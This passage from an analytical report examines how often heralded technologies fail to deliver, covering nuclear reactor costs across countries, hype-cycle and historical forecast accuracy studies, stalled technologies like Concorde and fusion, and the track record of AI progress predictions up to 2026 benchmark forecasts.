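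They also accused Lovering and her co-authors of selecting favourable data. One chart that combined several countries left out West Germany, Canada and India, where costs had risen. The French figures came from the national audit office, which had excluded €10 billion of engineering, labour and other costs. They therefore put the whole programme at €73 billion instead of €83 billion, or €106 billion with interest. The falling costs of the 1950s and early 1960s came largely from small demonstration reactors, which are little guide to the costs of the large plants that followed. South Korea's figures came from the utility that built the reactors and were not independently audited.

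Koomey, Hultman and Grubler also complained that nobody could check the data, but the Breakthrough Institute now offers the data for download. Their other objections still weaken the claim that costs have no tendency to rise. They found that South Korea was the only country in the dataset where overnight costs appeared to fall in the modern era.

Lovering and her co-authors are still right that the American cost increase was not typical. The two groups agree that no single learning rate applies to nuclear power everywhere, because costs depend on each country's institutions and history.

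Their disagreement about interest is partly about which question to ask. Overnight cost, which excludes interest, is a reasonable way to judge whether builders became more efficient, but a poor way to explain why utilities stopped buying reactors, because utilities had to pay the interest.

### Four countries compared

If the reactors themselves caused the cost increase, similar reactors should have become more expensive everywhere. The United States, France, South Korea and China offer a rough natural experiment, since the last three all began with imported or adapted foreign designs. The table shows overnight costs in 2010 dollars, compiled by Pielke, except for the French increase, which is an estimate from *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025). The Chinese construction times come from the same paper.

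| Country | Cost per kilowatt | Construction time |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about $1,000 in the 1960s; up to about $11,000 for reactors finished after 1979 | 40–60 months, later 150–200 |
| France | at least doubled | 65–90 months for the first large series |
| South Korea | $3,500 for the reactor begun in 1972; $1,690 for those begun in 1997; $1,762–2,061 for those begun in 2008–2013 | 50–58 months around 2000, later 72–79 |
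| China | $5,180 for the plant begun in 1987; about $1,300 for the newest design | 60–72 months |

The low Asian costs are less certain than the American ones. Eash-Gates and colleagues say that independently verified figures for China, Japan and South Korea are largely missing, and Liu and colleagues warn that exchange rates and inflation distort comparisons between countries. The size of China's improvement also depends on the starting point. Its newest reactors cost about a quarter as much as its first large plant, an expensive import from France, but Liu and colleagues describe costs as halving by the early 2000s and staying largely stable since. Construction times are harder to misstate, and China builds reactors in about half the time France or the United States takes.

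South Korea and China shared several conditions that the United States lacked. A single South Korean company designs, builds and operates all the country's reactors, and from 1984 the country built one standard design repeatedly. China gave its state-owned developers cheap loans, kept its rules stable and gradually replaced imported parts with domestic ones, some at half the cost. American utilities bought dozens of designs from four competing manufacturers.

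This is good evidence that institutions matter, but it doesn't show which ones matter most. China also had rapidly growing demand for electricity, high labour productivity and low interest rates for reactor builders, so it avoided nearly every problem that American utilities faced in the 1970s. Both Asian countries started late and could import designs that others had paid to develop. Some of their savings came from replacing expensive imports, which a country can do only once.

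France is the hardest case for a purely institutional explanation. It had one state-owned utility that built reactors in long series, much as South Korea did later, yet its costs at least doubled. They rose modestly within each series and jumped when the country moved to larger and more complex designs. Liu and colleagues blame the policy decision to replace a proven American design with a national one. Grubler, in a 2010 study that Pielke discusses, argued that reactors tend to become more complex as the technology develops, because designers keep making them larger and adding safety systems. South Korea's experience suggests that a country can resist this tendency for decades, although its newest and larger reactors also cost more and took longer to build than earlier ones.

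Technical causes probably made high costs possible, and institutions then strongly influenced how high they went. A reactor is a huge, safety-critical structure that thousands of people assemble on site over many years, so mistakes, delays and rule changes are expensive. A country with a fixed design and experienced builders can avoid many of these problems.

The two newest American reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, show how hard it is to regain that experience. They were built mostly in the 2010s, when interest rates were low and Three Mile Island was decades in the past, but they still cost about $35 billion. Before interest, and in 2010 dollars, the cost was $7,730 per kilowatt. Pielke's explanations include incomplete engineering at the start, late deliveries, components that failed tests and an inexperienced workforce. The country had built almost no reactors for thirty years, so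 the stall was itself raising costs. Unit 4 cost less to build than Unit 3, which suggests the builders learned from the first reactor, but American utilities had no other large reactors under construction where they could apply those lessons.

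## How often do heralded technologies fail to deliver?

A base rate needs many cases, and nuclear power is only one. People who have tried to count how often promising technologies disappoint have mostly used either lists of predictions in old books and reports or the yearly charts of new technologies that Gartner, an American research and advisory firm, has published since 1995. In most of these counts, fewer than half of the technologies did what people had expected, but the definitions of failure differ too much for an average to be meaningful.

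### Counts from the hype cycle

Gartner's charts place each technology on a curve called the hype cycle. A breakthrough attracts attention, and expectations climb to a peak. Products then disappoint their users, and interest falls into the "trough of disillusionment". Technologies that recover climb a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity", where ordinary businesses use them. According to David Gerard, a system administrator who writes critically about cryptocurrency, the idea came from a 1992 article by Howard Fosdick. Fosdick had noticed that publicity for an innovation peaks well before corporate computing departments find it useful. The Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn adapted his graph three years later.

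In 2016 Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, compared Gartner's old charts with what had happened since, because he could find no article that did so. His article begins with the chart from 1995. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising computer code, is now commonplace. Emergent computing has vanished from public discussion. Speech recognition seemed almost finished in 1995 but took decades longer to mature.

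Mullany's main sample was the 200 or so technologies that had appeared on Gartner's chart of emerging technologies since 2000. Only a handful, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, appeared early and then moved along the curve roughly as Gartner predicted. About 50 appeared in one year and never again. Of those that Gartner followed for several years, around a fifth became obsolete before reaching the mainstream. Gartner's predictions held up "not that well", according to *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*, from Mullany's firm, Icon Ventures.

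That fifth is the closest figure to a failure rate in Mullany's article, but it leaves out the technologies that appeared only once. If all 50 of those failed, along with a fifth of the other 150, the failure rate would be 40 percent (80 of 200). The true rate is probably lower, because a technology can also leave the chart when it succeeds or when Gartner renames it.

*Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (*The Economist*, 2024) extended Mullany's work. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle, from excitement through disappointment to wide use, and that six in ten of those that reach the disappointment stage do not recover.

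The six-in-ten failure rate covers only technologies that have already disappointed, not new technologies in general. Suppose that both estimates describe the same 100 technologies. If the 20 that complete the cycle are the four in ten that recover from the trough, then 50 entered the trough and 30 never left it. The other 50 never went through a trough. Some of them spread without a period of disappointment, and others faded before anyone expected much of them. In this example, 30 percent of all technologies rose, fell and stayed down, compared with 60 percent of those that entered the trough.

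The higher figure may be the relevant one for generative AI, which Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* places in the trough that follows the peak. But this placement describes people's expectations, and AI capabilities can keep rising while expectations fall.

*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a 2020 study by Kaivo-Oja of 151 emerging technologies, most of which passed through all five stages and reached widespread acceptance. That result is hard to reconcile with the estimate of a fifth. The discrepancy may be partly because there is no fixed test for whether a technology has passed through a stage. Gartner's analysts decide where each technology sits, and researchers using different rules can easily disagree about whether the same technology had a trough.

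Researchers who tested Gartner's placements were mostly unimpressed. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, followed 46 technologies through Gartner's reports on energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009. For three of them, tidal power, solar panels and a method of burning coal as gas, they compared the reports with counts of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticised Gartner's approach and recommended that the firm base its curve on a mathematical model. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's databases for hype cycles and found inconsistencies. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) proposes a theory to explain the hype cycle but acknowledges that researchers had found little experimental support for the cycle.

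Individual entries also look odd in retrospect. Gerard points out that the smartphone appeared on the slope of enlightenment in 2006 without having been through a peak. An omission that large makes the charts an unreliable source for a base rate. The Gartner counts are good evidence that recovery from a trough is far from certain, but weak evidence for any particular percentage.

### Looking back at old forecasts

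One advantage of old forecasts over the hype cycle is that the forecasters often named a date. The best-known list is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, founder of the Hudson Institute, and his colleague Anthony Wiener. They listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts from industry and universities to each score all 100 forecasts from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 "Not Yet", 4 a plain error and 5 a forecast that made the judge wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower. About 45 percent were accurate by this test.

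The test is rather strict. If five judges gave a forecast a 2 and three gave it a 3, the average would be 2.375 and the forecast would count as a miss, even though most judges thought it had come true. Vague wording made such splits more likely. The judges agreed about direct satellite broadcasts to homes, for example, but not about "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident than 45 percent, writing that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considers whether they meant something weaker, since many of the forecasts were so radical, but concludes that they probably meant what they wrote. His evidence is a shorter list in the same book of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which Kahn and Wiener would have bet at even money,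 give or take a factor of five. The top of that range, five to one in favour, is a probability of 83 percent, so they must have thought the 100 "very likely" innovations more probable than that.

Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, including health, materials, defence and transport. About 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, but fewer than half were right in each of the other fields. The four best-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and many uses for lasers. The four worst-rated were long human hibernation, short human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining and power generation, and cheap missile defence.

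Albright attributes success in computing to sustained trends. Falling costs brought in more users and developers, whose work then lowered costs further. Kay (1998) reached a similar view of the same period in *The future is not what it used to be*. He writes that someone in 1966 who projected past progress in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than arrived, and would have underestimated only electronics.

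Forecasters did no better in an earlier period. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that less than half of the predictions Americans made in that period had come true or were coming true. This test is more generous than Albright's because it gives credit for partial progress, and it allowed at least 36 years for a prediction to come true. Technical expertise helped only a little, and expertise in the specific subject did not help. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

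Wise also found that people predicted the effects of a technology significantly less accurately than the technology itself. This matters because whether a technology fizzles depends on its effects. An invention can arrive on schedule and count as a hit in Albright's survey, but still change everyday life far less than its promoters expected.

Shannon Fye, Steven Charbonneau, Jason Hay and Carie Mullins tested nine attributes of forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), and found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Shorter-range forecasts did better than longer-range ones, and quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts about computers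 and robots again did better than the rest.

The most surprising result is that the forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. If that is typical, the common belief that technology forecasts are nearly always too optimistic comes partly from remembering unrepresentative examples.

In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) checked predictions from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. They rated the overall accuracy as quite high, but it differed greatly between technologies that gather and process information and those that work by physical effects.

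Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned Mullins to carry out a further review to find out whether forecasts ten or more years ahead deserve any trust. She finished it in 2018. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, describes the results as difficult to learn from. Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge. One forecast from 1964 was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether it was right depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of users or billions.

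Even when forecasts are precise, a hit rate means little unless one knows how hard the questions were. A forecaster who predicts only that the population will grow can score 100 percent. Mullins and her colleagues compared their forecasts with random guesses, but Muehlhauser did not find the comparison convincing. Few of the original forecasters gave probabilities either, so it is hard to tell whether they were overconfident. A hit rate of 50 percent is poor for people who were 90 percent sure but good for people who were 50 percent sure.

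There is better evidence from outside technology on how forecast accuracy changes with the time horizon. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of expert political judgement, forecasts covering mostly three to five years were less accurate, and closer to chance, than those covering one or two. Muehlhauser notes that the gap was smaller than he had assumed from hearing people cite the study. Few of the study's ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock published in 2005, and the questions were about topics such as elections and defence budgets.

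### Four technologies that stalled

Apart from nuclear power, supersonic passenger flight is the clearest case of a technology whose deployment stalled. Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in 1962, and airlines later took options on more than 70, but only Air France and British Airways bought any. The manufacturers built 20 aircraft, including six for testing and development. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 until 2003. It did what its designers had promised, but it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet. Its sonic boom also led the United States to ban civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which removed many of the best routes. Congress had already stopped funding an American rival in 1971.

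Fusion power has not advanced far enough for its deployment to stall. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. No fusion plant has yet supplied electricity to a grid. In December 2022 an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a fuel pellet by hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. The builders of ITER, a large international reactor in France, once planned to start experiments in 2016 and now plan to start in 2034. The failure is technical, though a lack of funding contributed to it. A 1976 American plan estimated that a demonstration plant could run by 1990 with the largest budget it considered and might never run with the smallest. Actual funding later fell below the smallest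 budget.

Hydrogen cars lost to battery cars. In 2003 President George W. Bush announced $1.2 billion for research and hoped that a child born that year would learn to drive in a hydrogen car. Toyota began selling one, the Mirai, in Japan in 2014, before that child was old enough to drive. But in 2024 people bought only about 13,000 hydrogen cars worldwide, compared with some 17 million plug-in cars. Japan's government had aimed for 200,000 hydrogen cars on its roads by 2025 and got fewer than 10,000. Drivers had little reason to buy a car they could refuel in few places, and companies had little reason to build stations for so few cars. Battery cars, which drivers could charge at home, met the original goal of a car without exhaust fumes.

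Crewed spaceflight stalled after Apollo because the US government, its only customer, cut funding. In September 1969, two months after the first Moon landing, a task group reporting to President Nixon proposed a lunar base, a space station for 50 to 100 people and a landing on Mars as early as the 1980s. Nixon approved only the space shuttle. Its planners expected dozens of flights a year, but it made 135 in thirty years. Nobody has landed on the Moon since December 1972, and the International Space Station usually houses about seven people. The rockets had worked, and six crews had landed on the Moon, but NASA's share of federal spending fell from over 4 percent in the mid-1960s to about 1 percent by 1975. Funding cuts like these fit Aaronson and Barak's political route to a fizzle, though that route is usually taken to mean restrictions.

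### Two that beat their forecasts

Solar power, unlike nuclear power, grew much faster than forecast. In 2009 the International Energy Agency expected the world's solar capacity to grow from 23 GW to 244 GW by 2030. Capacity passed that level in 2016 and exceeded 1,800 GW by the end of 2024.

The error came from assuming that growth would slow. Solar capacity has to grow by about 12 percent a year to go from 23 to 244 GW in 21 years. It had recently been growing by 40 percent a year or more, and it continued at about 40 percent until 2016. The nuclear forecasters of the 1970s had also assumed a slowdown, but growth slowed much more than they expected. A forecaster could not have told the two cases apart from a steep growth curve alone. Costs were a better clue, because solar panels had been getting cheaper for decades as production increased, while American reactors were becoming more expensive.

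Mobile phones are a more extreme example. In the early 1980s, consultants at McKinsey advised the telephone company AT&T that about 900,000 would be in use by 2000. Accounts differ on whether this figure was for the United States or the world, but by the end of 2000 the United States alone had about 109 million subscribers, some 120 times the forecast.

*The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, cites wireless telephones and computers as technologies whose success surprised even some of their inventors. Forecasts for a single industry can be too optimistic about one technology and too pessimistic about another. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2007) reviewed five decades of American forecasts and found that technologies for integrating factory systems disappointed in the 1980s, while the internet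 spread much faster than expected in the 1990s.

### Why the rates differ

The main counts differ both in who picked the items and in what an item had to do to succeed:

| Count | Who picked the items | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mullany | Gartner | Appeared early, then moved along the curve roughly as predicted | A handful of about 200 |
| *The Economist* | Gartner | Recovered after entering the trough | 4 in 10 |
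| Albright | Kahn and Wiener | Judges' average score of 2 or lower | About 45 in 100 |
| Wise | Wise, from American predictions | Fulfilled or in progress | Less than half |

Mullany's count of only a handful looks much worse than the other results because he was testing whether technologies follow Gartner's curve. A technology that became universal without going through a trough counts against the curve even though it succeeded. His result is therefore better evidence of how predictable a technology's path is than of how often technologies succeed.

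The measured failure rate also depends on who compiles the list. Kahn and Wiener set out to identify striking innovations, and bold predictions fail more often than cautious ones. Gartner has to fill a chart every year, so it includes passing fashions. Technologies that had already attracted large investments would probably fail at a different rate from those on either list.

Late arrivals can change a rate more than anything else. Albright's judges had to score a forecast as "Not Yet" if it might still come true, and his rule then usually counted it as a miss. Suppose that some of the 55 misses on Kahn and Wiener's list arrived after 2000, and that a new count treats these as successes:

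| Misses that arrived late | Successes in 100 | Failures in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 55 |
| 11 (a fifth) | 56 | 44 |
| 22 (two fifths) | 67 | 33 |
| 44 (four fifths) | 89 | 11 |

The failure rate falls from 55 to 33 percent if only two fifths of the misses were late rather than wrong. But for Kahn and Wiener's success rate to reach 90 percent, the lower end of their 90 to 95 percent range, 45 of the 55 misses would have had to come true eventually.

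Whether a late arrival should count as a failure depends on how late it is. One forecast in Mullins's data, made in 1972, was that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It was about 370 that year and reached 380 around 2005. Calling that a failure seems harsh. But fusion power is already half a century behind Bhabha's date, and anyone who planned around his forecast got nothing from it. A fizzle, as defined here, lasts for decades, so a count of fizzles should include delays like fusion's but not delays of a few years. None of the four counts in the table records delays in a way that would allow this.

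Memory distorts informal counts in both directions. Mullany, quoted by Gerard, blames survivor bias, because we live among the technologies that succeeded and forget the others, and hindsight bias, because people remember their predictions as better than they were. But some failures are more memorable than most successes. Many people remember Concorde, while few remember that anyone once doubted there was a market for the mobile phone. The four stalls described above are famous because they were stalls, so they illustrate how technologies fail but can't be used to estimate how often.

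Finally, most counts give every item the same weight. By 2009 Gartner was tracking 1,650 technologies and trends in 79 areas, according to Comms Business' *Gartner’s 2009 Hype Cycle evaluates maturity of 1,650 technologies* (2009). Most were products or methods for a single industry, and nobody outside it would have noticed if one had disappeared. A minor product can also vanish because a competitor brought out a better one. Fenn's examples of technologies at the peak of inflated expectations that year were cloud computing, e-books and internet television, all of which millions of people now use. A technology with hundreds of possible uses can fail at many of them and still matter a great deal.

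Economists call a technology general-purpose, as they do electricity and computers, only after it has found uses throughout the economy, so the failure rate in that class is zero by definition. A fair count would start from technologies that people expected to become general-purpose, including nuclear power, and follow every one of them for several decades. The studies above did not do this. The closest substitute is Albright's 80 percent for computers and communications, which comes from one list of forecasts made during an unusually good period for electronics.

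## How often have predictions of AI progress failed?

Since the 1950s, people have predicted when human-level AI would arrive, when particular products would be in wide use, and how AI systems would score on specific tests. A single failure rate for all these predictions would be misleading, because the early dates for human-level AI passed without it, while many recent forecasts of test scores have been too low.

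### Human-level AI by a date

In November 1957 Herbert Simon told a meeting of American operations researchers that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". He had prepared the speech with Allen Newell, his co-author on an early program that could prove theorems. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, made four predictions for the next ten years:

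| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, in 1996 |
| A computer will write music that critics value | Arguable; a computer in Illinois was already composing in 1957 |
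| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | Did not happen |

None of the four predictions had clearly come true by 1967, and two took about thirty years longer than expected. Some accounts make the psychology prediction look more successful than it was. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes it as covering theories in the form of computer programs "or of qualitative statements", which would make it almost impossible for the prediction to fail. Gigerenzer and Goldstein give the full wording, in which the qualitative statements must be about the characteristics of computer programs.

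These were predictions of particular achievements. Simon and Newell also expected machines to handle the whole range of problems that people handle, but they gave no date more exact than "in a visible future", so nobody can say when that prediction fails. Simon was more definite in 1965, when he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

By then researchers had programs that solved small problems well but often failed on larger ones. In a 1973 review, James Lighthill blamed the "combinatorial explosion". A program that considers ten options at each step has to search 100,000 sequences to look five steps ahead, and ten billion for ten steps. Lighthill concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. The American defence agency that paid for much AI research also became less willing to support open-ended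 work, and the first AI winter followed.

Interest recovered in the 1980s because of expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules taken from interviews with specialists. Some worked well. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one to choose the parts for customers' orders and reported savings of tens of millions of dollars a year. But the rules were expensive to keep up to date, and the programs failed on cases the rules did not cover. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987.

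In 1982, Japan's government began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason, hold conversations and translate between languages. The project cost about $400 million and produced working parallel computers, but it ended in 1992 without achieving those abilities. By then the second AI winter had begun.

AI fell short of the expectations of 1957 for about half a century, long enough to count as a fizzle as defined here, and then recovered. The computers of the 1960s were far too slow for the methods that later succeeded, and nobody at the time could have known how long the wait would be.

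*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from the 1950s. Experts and non-experts alike most often expected it 15 to 25 years after they made their prediction. This supports the old saying that human-level AI is always twenty years away. The paper found no support for another popular theory, that people expect it to arrive just before their own deaths.

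Armstrong and Sotala also reported, wrongly, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of other people. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a mistake in constructing and interpreting a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

Published predictions probably also make researchers as a group look more optimistic than they were. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, suggests this is because optimists are more likely to become AI experts and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. In the early 1970s, the British researcher Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people as made the known published predictions from before 1980. His results support this view, since they suggest that most computer scientists did not expect human-level AI before 2014.

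### Products in wide use by a date

In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people could experience driverless cars within five years. In 2016 Ford promised to have cars without steering wheels in commercial service by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. All three predictions failed, and Ford closed its driverless-car venture in 2022.

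A pessimistic prediction about driverless cars did no better. In June 2020 Cross wrote in *An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in*, an article in *The Economist*, that driverless cars "may never arrive at all". Four months later Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless ride service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona. By early 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week in several American cities. Driverless cars now work but are still far from wide use. Uber, by comparison, arranges more than 200 million trips a week worldwide.

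In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said it was "quite obvious that we should stop training radiologists", the doctors who interpret medical scans. He expected AI to outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Four years later, as Cross noted, the world still had too few radiologists. Hospitals are still hiring them, and in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology. Hinton's ten-year deadline ends in late 2026.

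Hinton has since said that he meant only the analysis of images and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. AI matches specialists on some narrow image-reading tasks. But radiologists also carry out procedures, advise other doctors and take legal responsibility for diagnoses, so a program that reads one kind of scan well replaces only a small part of their job. Following his advice about training would have made the shortage worse.

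### Scores on named tests

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting contests). Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to what later happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
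|---|---|---|
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

About one in 43 events given a probability of 2.3 percent should happen, so the Olympiad result alone could have been bad luck. It is harder to explain all four results that way. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But the same improvements in language models raised the scores on all of these tests, so the results are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones.

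The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the machines removed 0.01 million. Across all 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

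The institute's later panel of AI experts also underestimated progress. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

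That score came from solving five problems out of 15. With so few problems, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 58 percent. A reader commented on the institute's post that four earlier models had together solved three of the same problems, though none had solved more than one. GPT-5.2 therefore solved only two problems that no model had solved before. The experts' forecast for 2026 was clearly too low, but the size of the jump is uncertain.

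Another survey produced forecasts that were mostly closer to the results. The website AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly from its own audience, to predict the best scores at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, but that half was about as accurate as the rest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, an analysis by a research organisation that tracks AI, compares their median forecasts with the results:

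| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |

Two of these forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The error on Cybench was large partly because some forecasters ignored the existing trend and others thought developers would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny.

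### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own development and becoming superhuman during 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland says in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that its timeline was similar to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. It is therefore reasonable to score the scenario as a forecast and not just an extreme possibility.

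AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures how fast events moved compared with the scenario. A pace of 50 percent would mean that progress took twice as long as predicted. Across the quantitative predictions for 2025, the pace was about 65 percent:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
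| OpenAI worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The 65 percent figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. If all 15 count equally, the average pace is 75 percent and the median is 84 percent. The project preferred to average by category so that computing power would not dominate the result.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a later assessment by the same project, put the pace at 70 to 90 percent, and Kokotajlo used about 75 percent in his own forecast. The increase from 65 percent may reflect a change in the comparison rather than faster AI progress, because the project had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the large miss on SWE-bench, and some older predictions about computing power. The project also graded its own predictions both times.

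At 75 percent of the predicted pace, a development that *AI 2027* predicted after 24 months would take 32. That eight-month error would be far smaller than the errors in predictions from the 1950s and 1960s. Its political predictions have been less accurate. *AI 2027* predicted that China would combine its AI companies into a single national effort by mid-2026, and the project has seen no sign of this.

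An earlier essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, forecast AGI (human-level AI) by 2027, and most of its predictions are still unresolved. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a forum post, rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track. It rates the prediction that open-source models would fade as wrong, and the other four as open or too early to grade.

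Heads of AI laboratories have also made predictions with specific dates. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. AI missed that date by a wide margin. In October even Google, a leading AI developer, said AI generated only about half of its code. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. He was partly right, since programmers adopted coding agents quickly, but AI Futures Project found that agents sold as personal assistants struggled to attract users. Altman also wrote in June 2025 that 2026 would probably bring systems that could arrive at new insights, which has happened in mathematics.

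The deadline for Anthropic's boldest prediction, that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027, has not yet passed. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the probability at about 6 percent.

Nearly all forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel also fall far short of laboratory leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The panel's disagreement with the laboratories is only modest evidence against them, because this is the same panel that expected LiveCodeBench Pro scores to rise so slowly.

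### Other forecasts that have come due

Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, assigned probabilities to dozens of dated predictions, and two have come true so far. They gave a 90 percent chance that by March 2027 AI agents would complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, with a 50 percent success rate. METR's measurements passed that level in February 2026. They also gave an 85 percent chance that a model would score above 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2026. Anthropic reported a score of about 94 percent for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

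Both predictions were short extensions of existing trends, so their success is weak evidence for the authors' bolder predictions about later decades. Their next deadline, the end of November 2026, will be a harder test. They gave a 60 percent chance that AI would outperform most trained people at forecasting geopolitical events by then. In *FutureEval Spring Results*, professional forecasters still beat the best bots on questions resolved between January and May. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) ranks bots above the public and about level with active forecasters, so the outcome may depend on who counts as trained.

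Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions its author made in January. The author gave AI about an 80 percent chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and a 20 percent chance of managing each of five harder ones. If those probabilities were right, AI should manage about five of the ten. By mid-August it had clearly managed two: finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably managed a third, a simple choose-your-own-adventure game.

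A fourth task was to write a paper good enough for a top mathematics journal. AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but it was unclear whether they could explain the results well enough to publish. AI did less well on the practical tasks. It was unclear whether it could organise a child's birthday party, and planning a wedding was far out of reach. The author judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than expected, but relied heavily on two AI models to do the scoring.

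A longer record comes from the *State of AI Report*, an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025. The report grades its own predictions and advises readers to treat the partial hits with suspicion. Only 48 percent were complete hits, but many of the predictions were deliberately bold, and many of the misses were early rather than wrong. In 2023, for example, the report predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. It marked this as a miss in 2024, but spending later passed that amount.

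### Announcements that AI had stalled

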